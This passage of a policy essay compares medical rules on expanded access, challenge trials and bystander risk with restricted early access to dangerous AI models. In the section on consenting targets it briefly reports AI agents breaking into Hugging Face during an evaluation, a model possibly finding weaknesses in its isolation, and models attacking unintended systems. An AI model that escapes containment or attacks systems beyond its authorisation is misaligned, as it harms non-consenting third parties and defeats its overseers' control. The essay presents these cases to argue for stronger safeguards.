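The patients in this case were asking to risk their own lives, but a company that wants a dangerous AI model would also be asking to put other people at risk. Its consent therefore gives it a weaker claim than the patients had. But the court did not decide whether giving patients more freedom would be good policy, and suggested that they take the question to Congress.

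### The Right to Try Act

Congress created a second route in 2018 with the Right to Try Act, which lets a patient with a life-threatening disease take an unapproved drug without permission from the FDA or an ethics board. The company can still refuse to provide the drug. The patient must have exhausted the approved treatments, be unable to join a trial and give written consent. The drug must have completed phase 1, which expanded access for one patient does not require. It must also be in active development and free of any FDA hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*.

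Few companies have supplied drugs under Right to Try. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) also requires companies to report how many patients they treated, but the FDA does not publish those numbers. FactCheck.org found no evidence for President Trump's claim that the law saved thousands of lives, and the White House supplied none when asked. In a survey of 238 community oncologists that FactCheck.org cites, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% Right to Try.

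The FDA already allowed nearly every request, so removing its veto changed little. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a working group on access to unapproved drugs at New York University, told FactCheck.org that large drug companies also have no incentive to avoid the FDA, because they want it to approve their products later. American AI developers have less reason to invite regulatory scrutiny, because they do not need comparable approval before selling a model.

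Supporters of Right to Try are still trying to extend it. *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026) describes a federal proposal to cover individualised treatments for patients with severely debilitating as well as life-threatening diseases. Montana has its own new law, and the first experimental drug was approved under it by September (MATR, *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law*, 2026).

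### Applying the drug rules to a defender

Suppose a water company wants to use an unreleased AI model to search its pump-control software for dangerous flaws. The company's need can be as serious as a patient's, because an attacker who got into the pumps could cut off a town's water. But the need is usually less certain, since the company may only suspect a flaw, whereas a doctor has diagnosed the patient's disease. A strict test of need might require evidence, such as recent attacks on similar companies. The emergency procedure would fit a company that has found an intruder in its network and needs help within hours.

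AI developers could also usefully adopt the drug rules' requirement that no satisfactory alternative exists. The water company could first try a public model with safeguards, such as Fable or GPT-6 Astra, or hire human testers. If these find and fix the flaws, the company does not need the restricted model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of their cyber programmes do not mention an entry check on whether an ordinary model would be enough. Under the requirement, a participant's case for access would weaken as public models improved.

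The requirement that the maker agree works much the same way in both fields, since an AI developer can turn the water company away. The rule against interfering with trials fits AI less well. The FDA worries that patients who can get a drug outside its trials will not join them, but a water company that uses a model does not leave the developer short of testers. Payment could interfere in a different way, by reducing the pressure on a developer to finish the safeguards needed for general release. Drug companies cannot profit from expanded access, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell restricted access. General release would often earn a developer more, though, which gives it a reason to finish the safeguards.

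Most AI access programmes have no equivalent of the FDA or an ethics board. The closest is the US government's role in reviewing applications for the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme. An outside reviewer with confidential test results from several developers might notice dangers that neither a customer, such as a water company, nor the developer supplying the model could see, much as the FDA corrects the doses that doctors propose.

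The evidence about safety also differs. Before patients get a drug through expanded access, researchers have usually given it to other people and measured its effects. AI developers also test their models before a restricted release, but tests like those OpenAI ran on Astra mainly show what a model can do. They are much weaker evidence of how often thieves will steal participants' logins, or how often the model will attack the wrong system in real use.

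The case for expanded access is strongest when the patient is dying, because an untested drug may then be no more dangerous than waiting. A water company seeking early access to an AI model is rarely in that position. It can often disconnect its pumps from the internet or wait for a safer model, and it would probably survive an attack. An attack might kill some of its customers, which is a good reason to hurry, but it means the company is accepting risks on their behalf as well as its own.

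The hardest condition to transfer to AI is the comparison of benefit and risk. For nearly all drugs, both fall on the patient, though a few treatments, such as pig-organ transplants, could spread an infection to other people. In the water company's case, the company and its customers would benefit, but a stolen or misused model could harm people anywhere. The FDA's rules require it to weigh the benefit to the patient, but they include no separate test for risks to strangers.

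The FDA also asks for more evidence as a programme grows. This makes sense for drugs because each new patient adds roughly one person to those at risk. Counting participants would badly understate the risk of an AI model. Project Glasswing has about 200 member organisations, but the attack its model built against wolfSSL could have harmed people far outside them. A comparable rule for AI would have to base the evidence required on how many people a participant could harm, even when only one organisation had access.

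## How do challenge trials justify deliberately exposing volunteers?

Unlike patients who take an unapproved drug, volunteers in a challenge trial are healthy and have little to gain. The case for exposing them therefore depends mostly on what other people gain from the results and on how well the researchers limit the harm.

*A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* found 308 studies published between 1980 and 2021, in which researchers exposed 15,046 people to a pathogen. In the studies that reported on serious adverse events (such as those leading to hospitalisation, lasting disability or death), 0.2% of participants had one related to the exposure. Unpleasant symptoms were much more common. In the studies that graded adverse events, 5.6% to 15.8% of participants had a severe one. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*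 found 29 serious adverse events in records covering about 3,000 exposed volunteers. That is a higher rate, but registry entries can include events that the infection did not cause.

### How researchers control the exposure

The first challenge trial with the virus that causes Covid-19 took place in Britain in 2021. In *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*, Killingley, Mann and colleagues describe infecting volunteers without knowing how ill they would become.

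They chose 36 people aged 18 to 29 and used blood tests, breathing tests and chest X-rays to exclude anyone with known risk factors for severe disease. Every volunteer received nose drops containing 10 units of the same well-characterised strain, where one unit is enough virus to infect half of the cell cultures exposed to it. An advisory group of the World Health Organization (WHO) had recommended starting at 100. The researchers would have raised the dose if too few volunteers had caught the virus, but 18 of the 34 in the main analysis did, within the target of 50% to 70%. A later British trial in people who already had antibodies raised the dose in steps from 10 units to 100,000, according to *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*.

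Killingley and colleagues first exposed three volunteers, then seven more. They planned to give these ten the antiviral drug remdesivir as soon as two consecutive swabs showed the virus. After an independent safety board reviewed the results, the team stopped this early treatment and exposed further groups of three, seven, seven and nine.

Each volunteer stayed in a room with negative air pressure, which stops contaminated air from flowing out, and staff monitored them around the clock. After the minimum stay of 14 days, all 18 infected volunteers still had measurable virus, so the researchers kept them for up to five more days, until the levels had fallen far enough. An antibody treatment was ready for anyone with warning signs such as a persistent fever or low blood oxygen, but nobody needed it. The researchers planned to follow the volunteers for a year.

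*Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (2022) gives the final results and reports no serious adverse events. Sixteen of the infected volunteers had mild or moderate symptoms, and 15 had a reduced or distorted sense of smell. In the earlier version, Killingley and colleagues reported that one volunteer's sense of smell was still measurably impaired after 180 days, although it was improving.

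The trial let researchers observe the first days of infection, which they usually miss because patients seek a test only once they feel ill. The virus typically became detectable in the throat about 40 hours after exposure, and even volunteers without symptoms carried large amounts of it. The team calculated that rapid tests twice a week could detect an infection before the person had produced 70% to 80% of their infectious virus.

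### Why a challenge trial needs so few people

Challenge trials need fewer participants than field trials, in which researchers vaccinate people and wait to see who falls ill. The clearest example is the trial behind Vaxchora, a single-dose cholera vaccine for American travellers. A field trial was not feasible because so few travellers catch cholera. Chen, Cohen and colleagues instead gave 197 healthy adults either the vaccine or a placebo and had 134 of them drink about 100,000 live cholera bacteria (*Single-dose Live Oral Cholera Vaccine CVD 103-HgR Protects Against Human Experimental Infection*, 2016). The bacteria came from a standard frozen stock, which lets researchers compare trials in different places and years.

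The researchers counted a case as moderate or severe if the volunteer passed at least three litres of diarrhoea.

| Group | Exposed | Moderate or severe cholera | Vaccine efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 66 | 39 (59.1%) | – |
| Vaccine, exposed after 10 days | 35 | 2 (5.7%) | 90.3% |
| Vaccine, exposed after 3 months | 33 | 4 (12.1%) | 79.5% |

Efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevents. After 10 days it was 1 − 5.7/59.1, or about 90%.

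An earlier field trial in North Jakarta, Indonesia, tested a vaccine made from the same weakened strain on 67,508 people and followed them for four years. Of the 33,812 who received the placebo, only 50 developed cholera, or about one in 680. At that rate, researchers would need about 26,000 unvaccinated people to observe the 39 cases that Chen and colleagues observed among 66. Most people in a field trial are never exposed to the bacteria, so they reveal very little about whether the vaccine works. A challenge trial exposes every participant at a known dose and time.

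The Jakarta trial put the vaccine's efficacy at only 14%. Chen and colleagues suspect that vaccinating so many people also protected their unvaccinated neighbours, which would have made the vaccine look weaker than it was. A challenge trial avoids this problem because the researchers expose each volunteer directly.

The FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in June 2016. According to the University of Maryland School of Medicine's *FDA Approves Vaccine for Cholera Invented and Developed at University of Maryland* (2016), this was the first time the agency had based an approval on a challenge trial. The trial did not show whether the vaccine would work everywhere. An older version had needed about ten times as many bacteria to produce an adequate immune response in people in poor countries.

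The cholera volunteers became much sicker than the Covid-19 volunteers. In the placebo group, 28 people lost at least five litres of fluid, more than all the plasma in an adult's blood. Chen and colleagues deliberately recruited many people with blood group O, who are more likely to develop severe cholera, to check that the vaccine protected them. They could accept this risk because doctors know how to treat cholera. Staff replaced the lost fluid and gave antibiotics to anyone who lost five litres, and to everyone else on the fourth day. The Covid-19 researchers had no treatment as dependable, so they relied much more on choosing volunteers who were unlikely to need treatment.

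### The ethical case

In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed using challenge trials to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. After the usual early safety tests, researchers would give about 100 volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then expose them to the virus, instead of running a conventional phase 3 trial on several thousand people. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people would receive it without being deliberately exposed, so that researchers could look for short-term side effects. Eyal and colleagues estimated that the plan could speed up licensure by several months, saving thousands or conceivably millions of lives.

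Eyal and colleagues argued that adults may accept danger for the sake of others, as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors do. Volunteers would have to pass several tests of whether they understood the risks. But consent and social value would not be enough. Researchers would also have to reduce the risk as far as they could and keep it below a ceiling that applies to even the most valuable trial.

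They did not put a number on this ceiling. In 2020, a WHO working group (Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues) reported in *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies* that about 1% of infected people aged 18 to 30 went to hospital and about 0.03% died. At those rates, if researchers infected 100 people of that age, they should expect about one to need hospital care, with about a 3% chance that somebody died. Healthy volunteers under close medical supervision should do better.

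Eyal and colleagues preferred to count only the risk that a trial adds. Someone who lives where the virus is spreading may catch it anyway, and in a trial they would at least have excellent care. The British study lends this some support, since two volunteers developed antibodies between screening and exposure, and another caught Covid-19 naturally within weeks of going home. Jamrozik and colleagues accepted that background risk matters, but they wanted the total risk to be low as well. Otherwise a dangerous trial could appear safe merely because its volunteers already faced high risk outside it. They would also exclude people whose background risk was high because of social injustice, since recruiting them would take advantage of that injustice.

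A trial had to meet all eight of the working group's criteria. These included scientific value, low risk, fair selection, public consultation and review by a specialised independent committee, ideally national or international. Researchers had to confirm consent again just before exposure and whenever important new evidence appeared. They also had to offer long-term follow-up and full compensation for any injury. In 2025 the WHO published a version for public health emergencies in general, *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies*. It has seven criteria, according to CIDRAP's *Standard Operating Procedures*, with public consultation now part of the criterion on coordinating research.

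To protect bystanders, Jamrozik and colleagues required protective equipment for staff and isolation until volunteers were no longer infectious. These measures work for a virus that clears within weeks, but protecting bystanders is harder when a virus can spread through sex long after the volunteer goes home, which was a worry in the debate over Zika trials.

### Unknown harm, missing cures and payment

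Critics objected that nobody knew enough about Covid-19 in 2020 to give informed consent. *Back to WHAT* argues that there were almost no data on long-term effects, so even Covid-19 researchers could not have volunteered on a sound basis. Jamrozik and colleagues saw the uncertainty as a reason for caution rather than a ban, pointing out that accepted malaria and influenza trials had also caused rare, severe and unexpected complications. Chiu and Hampshire (2025), in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’*, also defended the British trial, saying it had followed the WHO framework and that the public had been widely consulted.

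Even when a trial follows the rules, an ethics board cannot check that an unknown risk is below the ceiling, though a volunteer can knowingly accept such a risk. Follow-up helps later volunteers more than the first ones, because any lasting damage it finds has already happened. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* describes how the British researchers tested volunteers' memory and thinking for about a year after exposure.

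Waiting for better evidence can also make a challenge trial less useful. When the British trial began in March 2021, doctors had a year's experience of Covid-19, so the objection was weaker than when Eyal and colleagues wrote. But conventional trials had already produced several vaccines, so a challenge trial could no longer speed up the first one.

A related objection was that doctors had no cure for volunteers who became seriously ill. *Vaccines for COVID-19* notes that researchers also run challenge trials with rhinovirus, which causes colds, and respiratory syncytial virus, although neither has a specific antiviral treatment. This only partly answers the objection, because those infections normally clear up without treatment, and in 2020 it was less certain that Covid-19 would do so in every healthy young adult. The British results suggest that careful selection mattered more than early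 treatment. Remdesivir had no clear effect in the six infected people who received it, although six is too few to tell whether it helped.

*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes a different worry, that a large payment might lead people to take risks they would normally refuse, hide their medical history or join several trials at once. Concealment is especially dangerous where screening is the main protection. *Payment in challenge studies* argues that an offer of money is not coercion, because people can decline it and be no worse off. It also argues that volunteers should be paid for the risk they take, and that guidelines which discourage this leave them underpaid. The argument about coercion seems right. Concealment remains a danger, but researchers can reduce it with their own medical tests, which they would have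 to run even if nobody were paid.

### Consenting users and consenting targets

Volunteers in a challenge trial consent to their own exposure, whereas those who consent in AI early access are usually not the ones exposed. For example, a bank that uses a restricted model is a consenting user, but the victim of any misuse will probably be someone else. A consenting target is a person or organisation that agrees to let the model act against it.

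A firm could become a consenting target by letting a model attack an isolated copy of its own network. The main features of a challenge trial carry over fairly well:

| Feature | British Covid-19 trial | Attack on a copied network |
|---|---|---|
| Known agent | One characterised strain | One fixed version of a model, with known test results |
| Low starting dose | 10 units of virus | One machine and few tools at first |
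| Low-risk subject | Healthy young adults | A copy with invented customer data that nobody relies on |
| Isolation | Negative-pressure rooms | No connection to the internet or the live network |
| Treatment | Antivirals, antibodies and hospital care | A way to stop the model, and clean backups |
| Follow-up | A year of checks | A search for hidden access or altered files |

The firm would also gain the statistical advantage of a challenge trial, because it would not have to wait for criminals to attack. It could make 50 copies of the network, add a new defence to half of them and count how often the model broke into the copies in each group. A ruined copy costs little to replace, so the firm could accept far more damage than an ethics board would allow in people.

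This arrangement protects bystanders only while the isolation holds. During a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI had chosen to run, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be a target. Unlike a virus, a capable model may study its enclosure and find a weakness that its builders missed. Before starting a trial, the firm would therefore need good evidence that the isolation works, and an independent reviewer should check that evidence.

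The model's discoveries can also cause harm outside the test, as the wolfSSL flaw could have done. The volunteers' infections ended within weeks, but a stolen exploit stays useful until everyone who runs the software has installed the fix, and the firm cannot consent on behalf of those other users.

The authorised penetration tests that OpenAI and Anthropic allow also depend on the target's consent. But unless the test runs on an isolated copy, only a rule, not a physical barrier, limits the participant to that target, so they may be able to point the same model at another network.

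For some dangerous capabilities, no suitable target could consent to a test. An electricity company can offer a replica of its control system, but it cannot agree to a blackout on behalf of a city. Although individual voters can join an experiment on whether a model changes their opinions, they cannot consent to having an election manipulated.

Consent most clearly falls short when a model could help someone make a pandemic pathogen. A biologist with early access to the model can consent only for themselves, and nobody can consent for everyone the pathogen might infect. Even if a volunteer offered to be infected with a new pathogen, researchers would have no reliable estimate of the risk to check against an acceptable limit, and one failure of isolation could start a pandemic. Developers therefore rely on proxy tasks instead.

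## What does medicine do when one patient's choice endangers others?

American research rules protect the people who join a study much better than the people around them. Volunteers must give informed consent, and an ethics board must find the risks to them reasonable. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* points out that the rules set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders and do not require their consent.

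The research rules do not mention bystanders, with two partial exceptions, according to SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a set of recommendations from a committee that advises the US health department. Researchers must report unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others", but only after the problem has arisen. In research on pregnant women, boards must also weigh the risk to the fetus. Boards are also told to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers.

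The Tuskegee syphilis study is the best-known case of harm to bystanders. The US Public Health Service observed infected men for decades without treating them, and some passed the disease on. From 1975 the government compensated 41 people who had not been subjects of the study but had probably caught syphilis as a result: 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren.

### Should ethics boards protect bystanders?

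An ethics board reads the plan for a study before the study begins, so it is well placed to notice dangers such as the risk that a live vaccine will infect a volunteer's family. The ethicists David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued in 2006 that boards should therefore consider risks to third parties whom the research directly affects. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007) that boards were the wrong bodies for the job.

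Hausman tested this view on a hard case. Doctors asked a board at the University of Wisconsin for permission to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient to keep the patient alive until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the liver might have brought a new infectious disease into the human population. The board considered only the risks to the patient, but it did so only after hearing that other people had been alerted to the public danger.

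Hausman agreed that somebody had to judge that danger, but argued that local boards cannot make public policy or coordinate their decisions. They also review only research on people, although experiments on plants or animals can endanger the public too. Protecting bystanders may conflict with protecting participants, a problem the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman had already raised. Bystanders also need a stricter standard than participants because they have not consented, and a board that handled both groups would probably treat them the same.

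The worry about standards is the hardest to answer. A board normally asks whether a study's benefits justify its risks, and it can accept quite large risks because the volunteers have agreed to them. Bystanders have not agreed, so the board would need a different standard for risks to them.

SACHRP nevertheless said that boards should consider bystanders when the risk to them exceeds the ordinary risks of daily life, particularly when they do not know about the risk or cannot protect themselves. Boards should ask how likely, severe and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly it follows from the research. The harm is direct if a volunteer infects a relative, but if the relative then reacts badly to an unusual treatment for the infection, the committee considers that reaction too remote. If a hospital has a biosafety committee, the board can rely on its expertise.

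Another proposal would move the decision away from local boards. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) proposed that the agencies that fund research take the lead. According to UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, the agencies would keep a national list of reviewers and look for studies that both pose a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves and combine a disputed risk with a benefit to society that depends heavily on circumstances. A small group from the list would then publish its opinion on whether the study should go ahead and with what precautions. This would answer Hausman's complaint about coordination, but a study funded entirely by a company could escape review.

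### Pig organs and lifelong monitoring

Human organs are scarce, so surgeons have begun to transplant organs from pigs. A pig organ can carry viruses into a patient with a deliberately weakened immune system, and a virus that adapted to the patient could spread to other people. Some pig retroviruses are part of the animal's own DNA, so breeders cannot remove them by keeping pigs in clean conditions. In 1999 Paradis and colleagues tested 160 people who had been treated with living pig tissue and found no sign of infection with these retroviruses. But many of the patients had been exposed only briefly, and a transplanted organ may stay in the body for years.

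The US Public Health Service's 2001 guideline on animal-to-human transplants tries to protect the public. Breeders must screen the source animals. Recipients accept lifelong medical monitoring, even if surgeons later remove the organ, and agree never to donate blood or tissue. Hospitals store samples for 50 years so that investigators can trace an infection that appears late. Recipients must also tell their close contacts about the risk. The guideline counts sexual partners and people who share a razor or toothbrush with the recipient as close contacts, but not people who merely live in the same house.

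Australian guidance, which SACHRP quotes, also requires ethics committees to consider whether an animal-to-human transplant study should proceed at all when some of the risks to the public are unknown and an infection from the animal could be catastrophic.

In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient for the first time. The patient, David Bennett, was dying of heart failure, and the FDA allowed the operation as emergency expanded access. Several transplant programmes had refused him a human heart because he had not kept to earlier treatment. That record would also matter to bystanders, because lifelong monitoring for infections he could pass on to them works only if he keeps coming back.

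Bennett died two months after the operation. Monitoring had found traces of a pig virus, porcine cytomegalovirus, in his blood 20 days after the transplant. The pig had tested negative, but the test used nasal swabs, which can miss a virus lying dormant in the organs. Mohiuddin and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the virus might have contributed to the heart's failure, and found no evidence that it had spread beyond the heart.

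In March 2024 surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital transplanted a pig kidney into Richard Slayman, again under expanded access. The biotechnology company eGenesis had inactivated 59 retrovirus sequences in the pig's DNA, which removed a risk present in the heart transplant. Slayman died about two months later, and the hospital reported no sign that the kidney was the cause.

The FDA cleared two formal trials of pig kidneys in 2025. United Therapeutics planned to start with six patients and expand to as many as 50, and eGenesis planned to treat 33. Surgeons in New York had done the first transplant in the United Therapeutics trial by November 2025. The trials will produce better evidence about whether the kidneys work, but they cannot soon rule out an infection that appears after 20 years, so the companies must keep following patients long after the main results are in.

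### The dispute over Zika

In 2016 researchers proposed infecting volunteers with Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, to test a vaccine. Most infected adults have mild symptoms or none, but infection during pregnancy can severely damage a fetus's brain. The US government asked an independent panel led by the bioethicist Seema Shah whether such a trial could be ethical.

The panel's report, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), found the known risks to volunteers comparable to those of early drug trials in healthy people. The most serious was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and affects about one or two in every 10,000 people infected. The risks to a fetus were much higher. A registry covering the United States and its territories had found birth defects in 6% of pregnancies with Zika infection, and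 a Brazilian study had reported abnormalities in 42%.

Researchers also did not know how long a volunteer would remain infectious. One man had infected his partner more than a month after falling ill. Tests had found the virus's genetic material in semen for about six months, though this material may remain after the virus can no longer infect anyone. Most challenge trials kept volunteers isolated for no more than ten days, which might be far too short.

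The panel concluded that risks to bystanders were acceptable only if researchers could reduce them to "near-zero", because bystanders generally could not know about the risks, avoid them or consent to them. It did not define "near-zero" with a number. For comparison, it cited malaria and dengue trials, where researchers can isolate volunteers until they test negative.

One of the panel's suggestions for meeting this standard was to enrol only women, even though the virus harms fetuses. Researchers can test a female volunteer for pregnancy, explain the danger and obtain her consent to use contraception. If they infect a man, he may pass the virus to a partner who becomes pregnant and has never heard of the trial.

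The panel said no only partly because of the risk to bystanders. Conventional vaccine trials were already under way, and the panel saw too little evidence that a challenge trial would speed them up. In February 2017 it therefore judged a challenge trial premature, but accepted that one could be justified later, especially if the epidemic faded and made conventional trials impractical.

Some of the researchers were angry, and one said the process had "slammed the door on progress". Two panel members, Franklin Miller and Anne Drapkin Lyerly, replied in The Hastings Center's *Navigating Ethics Review of Human Infection Trials With Zika* that infecting a bystander could damage public trust in other research, which would also hold back progress.

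Anna Durbin of Johns Hopkins University, who wanted to run the trial, told IRB Advisor, a newsletter for ethics boards, that sexual transmission was uncommon. More than 40,000 travellers had caught Zika, and doctors had recorded only about 40 cases of sexual transmission. The true rate may have been higher, since an infected partner with no symptoms might never have seen a doctor. Durbin agreed with the panel that researchers lacked good data on infectious virus.

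The epidemic then faded, as the panel had foreseen, and the argument for a challenge trial became stronger. Reuters' *Scientists infect volunteers with Zika in hunt for vaccines, treatments* reports that US regulators and the WHO judged the Johns Hopkins study safe and scientifically important. Durbin's team reported its first results in 2023. It had injected 20 women with one of two Zika strains and eight with a placebo, according to Healio's *Researchers infect women with Zika virus to help find a vaccine* (2023). All 20 women given the virus became infected and had mild illness. They stayed in hospital until they were free of the virus.

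The team studied women first and men afterwards. The trial, registered as NIAID's *Evaluation of Two Zika Viruses for Use in Controlled Human Infection Models*, required volunteers to pass a comprehension test without help and stay in hospital for at least nine days. After going home, women had to keep using condoms or another barrier method until day 56, and men until day 90. Women who could become pregnant also needed effective contraception. Once volunteers had left hospital, bystanders' safety depended partly on the volunteers' honesty.

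A second study, NIAID's *Evaluation of the Protective Efficacy of TV003 or Previous Zika Infection*, used isolation more selectively. Its entry criteria required volunteers to agree to a hospital stay of at least six days only if the researchers expected to begin infecting people between 16 March and 30 October. This was presumably because mosquitoes are active in those months and could carry the virus to neighbours. In winter, condoms and contraception could block the remaining routes of transmission. NIAID lists the study as completed in September 2025, with 27 participants.

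### Can a dangerous participant leave?

American volunteers may normally leave a study at any time without penalty, but an infectious volunteer who leaves the building could harm someone else. The Zika panel proposed that such volunteers could quit the study immediately but would have to stay in the isolation unit until it was safe to release them. Researchers would stop collecting data about them once they quit.

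The panel compared this to quarantine, which must be necessary, no more restrictive than it has to be, and open to appeal. Volunteers must also learn before they join that they may have to stay after they quit. *Fourth Controlled Human Infection Model (CHIM) meeting* (Kapulu, Manda-Taylor and colleagues, 2024) discusses a malaria study with a simpler solution. Because malaria is curable, anyone who needs to leave early completes treatment first.

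These limits are tolerable because they last for days or weeks. A pig-organ recipient accepts monitoring for life. Some ethicists, including Spillman and Sade in 2007, have argued that before surgery, recipients should have to give up the right to withdraw from monitoring. It is unclear how anyone would enforce this. Health authorities can isolate a person with a dangerous infection, but a hospital can hardly force a healthy person to have yearly blood tests for decades. In practice, doctors depend on choosing patients who will cooperate, which is difficult when the patient is dying and would agree to almost anything.

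### Drugs that can injure a fetus

Two approved drugs, thalidomide and isotretinoin, pose a well-understood danger to bystanders because they cause serious birth defects. Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative and for morning sickness, and it injured more than 10,000 babies around 1960. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, but only with strict controls on its distribution. Isotretinoin treats severe acne, and since 2006 American patients have been able to get it only through a programme called iPLEDGE.

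Doctors, pharmacies and patients must all register with iPLEDGE. A patient who could become pregnant needs two negative pregnancy tests before starting treatment and another before each new supply. She must either use two forms of contraception or commit to abstinence, from a month before treatment until a month after it. The pharmacist checks a central system before handing over the pills and can supply no more than 30 days' worth, so a patient who misses a test runs out of the drug.

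The thalidomide programme has similar rules and also covers men, who must use condoms because the drug can pass into semen. It is hard to tell how much these rules achieve, because most American patients now take thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a cancer that mainly affects older people, and few of them could become pregnant anyway. Cases in South America suggest that the danger is real where controls are weaker. Castilla and colleagues reported in 1996 that 34 children had been born there with thalidomide injuries after 1965, mostly in areas where leprosy was common.

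There is better evidence on isotretinoin, and the results are disappointing. In 2011 Shin and colleagues used records from a large American health system to compare iPLEDGE with the looser programme it had replaced. Pregnancies fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tkachenko and colleagues counted 6,740 pregnancies during isotretinoin treatment in reports to the FDA from 1997 to 2017. The annual number peaked at 768 in 2006 and was between 218 and 310 after 2011. The peak may partly reflect better reporting in iPLEDGE's first year, and the later fall may be partly due to better contraception, so we cannot tell from these figures how well the programme works. But they do show that pregnancies still occurred despite registration, monthly tests and checks at the pharmacy.

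iPLEDGE's likely weakness is that it can verify a pregnancy test but not what the patient does during the following month. By the time a test detects a pregnancy, the drug may already have reached the embryo, so monthly testing can shorten the exposure but only contraception can prevent it.

The controls also burden patients who pose no such risk. When iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients, including women who could not become pregnant and men, could not get into their accounts and had to interrupt treatment. In 2023 the FDA told the manufacturers to relax several rules, including one that had made some patients wait 19 days if they failed to collect their first prescription within a week.

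### Common rules for protecting bystanders

In all three cases, doctors or regulators identify who might be harmed and block the route the harm would take. They give the participant duties that last as long as the danger does, and they refuse access if the protection is inadequate.

| | Pig organ | Zika study | Isotretinoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | Close contacts, then the public | Partners, fetuses and neighbours | A fetus |
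| How the route is blocked | Screened pigs; no blood donation | Hospital stay; condoms and contraception | Contraception; no pills without a negative test |
| How long the duties last | For life | Until day 56 for women, day 90 for men | Until a month after treatment |
| When to refuse | The danger to the public is too great or uncertain | The risk to bystanders cannot be brought near zero | The patient is pregnant or has not been tested |

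iPLEDGE is the most similar of the three to a restricted AI model that runs on the developer's servers. A pharmacist needs authorisation for each month's pills, and a developer can similarly check each request. The pharmacist's job is easier, though, because the harm can reach a fetus by only one route and a cheap test detects pregnancy. Developers have no comparable test for a participant's intentions.

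The Zika panel's approach to withdrawal would suit AI programmes. A security firm can stop using a restricted model, but its staff will still know about any unrepaired flaws that the model found. The firm should be free to leave the programme and stop sharing data about its own work, but it should have to protect those findings until the software's users have installed the repairs. The firm should know this before it joins, as in the Zika trial.

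AI developers could also copy the panel's rule on compensation. The panel wanted the trial's sponsors to insure bystanders as well as volunteers, so that anyone who caught Zika because of the study would get free care and compensation for financial losses. Developers could buy similar insurance for the victims of a participant's misuse, though a victim might struggle to prove which model had produced the attack. SACHRP's test of directness would be a poor guide to who qualifies for compensation, because a criminal's decision usually comes between the model's release and the harm, so a strict reading could exclude most victims.

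The panel's near-zero standard is much harder to meet. A developer that gives a model like Mythos to 200 organisations cannot show that no login will ever leak, so it would probably have to refuse them all. But medicine does not apply that standard everywhere. Regulators have kept isotretinoin on the market despite hundreds of reported pregnancies a year, because withdrawing it would harm the many patients with severe acne whom it helps.

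Refusing access can also leave bystanders in danger, for example if attackers are about to obtain an equally capable model. A developer could therefore argue for accepting more than a near-zero risk. It would then need evidence that early access would make bystanders safer, just as the Zika researchers needed evidence that their trial would speed up a vaccine.

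## What can a user's consent permit, and what can it not?

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* explains that competent adults can permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights, provided they understand what they are permitting. A surgeon's cut, for example, would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it. People can also consent to risk. A climber who knowingly accepts the dangers of a mountain has no complaint against a careful guide if a rock falls. Lawyers express this principle as *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that a willing person suffers no wrong.

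A bank that accepts a risky AI model may likewise give up its own complaint against the developer, if its consent is valid. Its consent doesn't settle whether other people still have complaints.

### Testing an organisation's consent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent must be informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of making the decision. To be informed, patients normally need to hear the relevant facts and understand them. They can also change their minds later, whereas commercial consent is usually binding, so somebody who has signed a contract to sell a car cannot simply back out. A bank that joins an early-access programme signs a commercial contract, and the law would not normally hold the developer to medical standards. But a developer that wants to justify its release by comparison with medicine should be able to meet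 those standards.

Developers often cannot measure a risk in advance, which makes it difficult to disclose. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, points out that laboratory tests may cover only the abilities developers already know about, and that the results may not carry over to a real workplace. Users may still be able to consent. Most ethicists accept that a patient can consent to a drug with unknown side effects if researchers have simply not had time to discover them. Likewise, a developer can tell a bank that it has never tested the model on a network as large as the bank's, and the bank can decide to go ahead. But if the developer has seen the model attack the wrong machine and does not disclose this, the bank's consent is not informed.

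The law has three standards for how much a doctor must disclose. Under the professional standard, doctors must disclose what their colleagues customarily disclose. This would not help much with restricted releases, which are too new to have settled customs. The reasonable person standard requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. The individual standard also takes account of what matters to the particular patient. It would suit early access best because organisations have different things to lose. For example, a hospital would want to know whether the model might interrupt the software that runs its ventilators, which would not matter to a bank.

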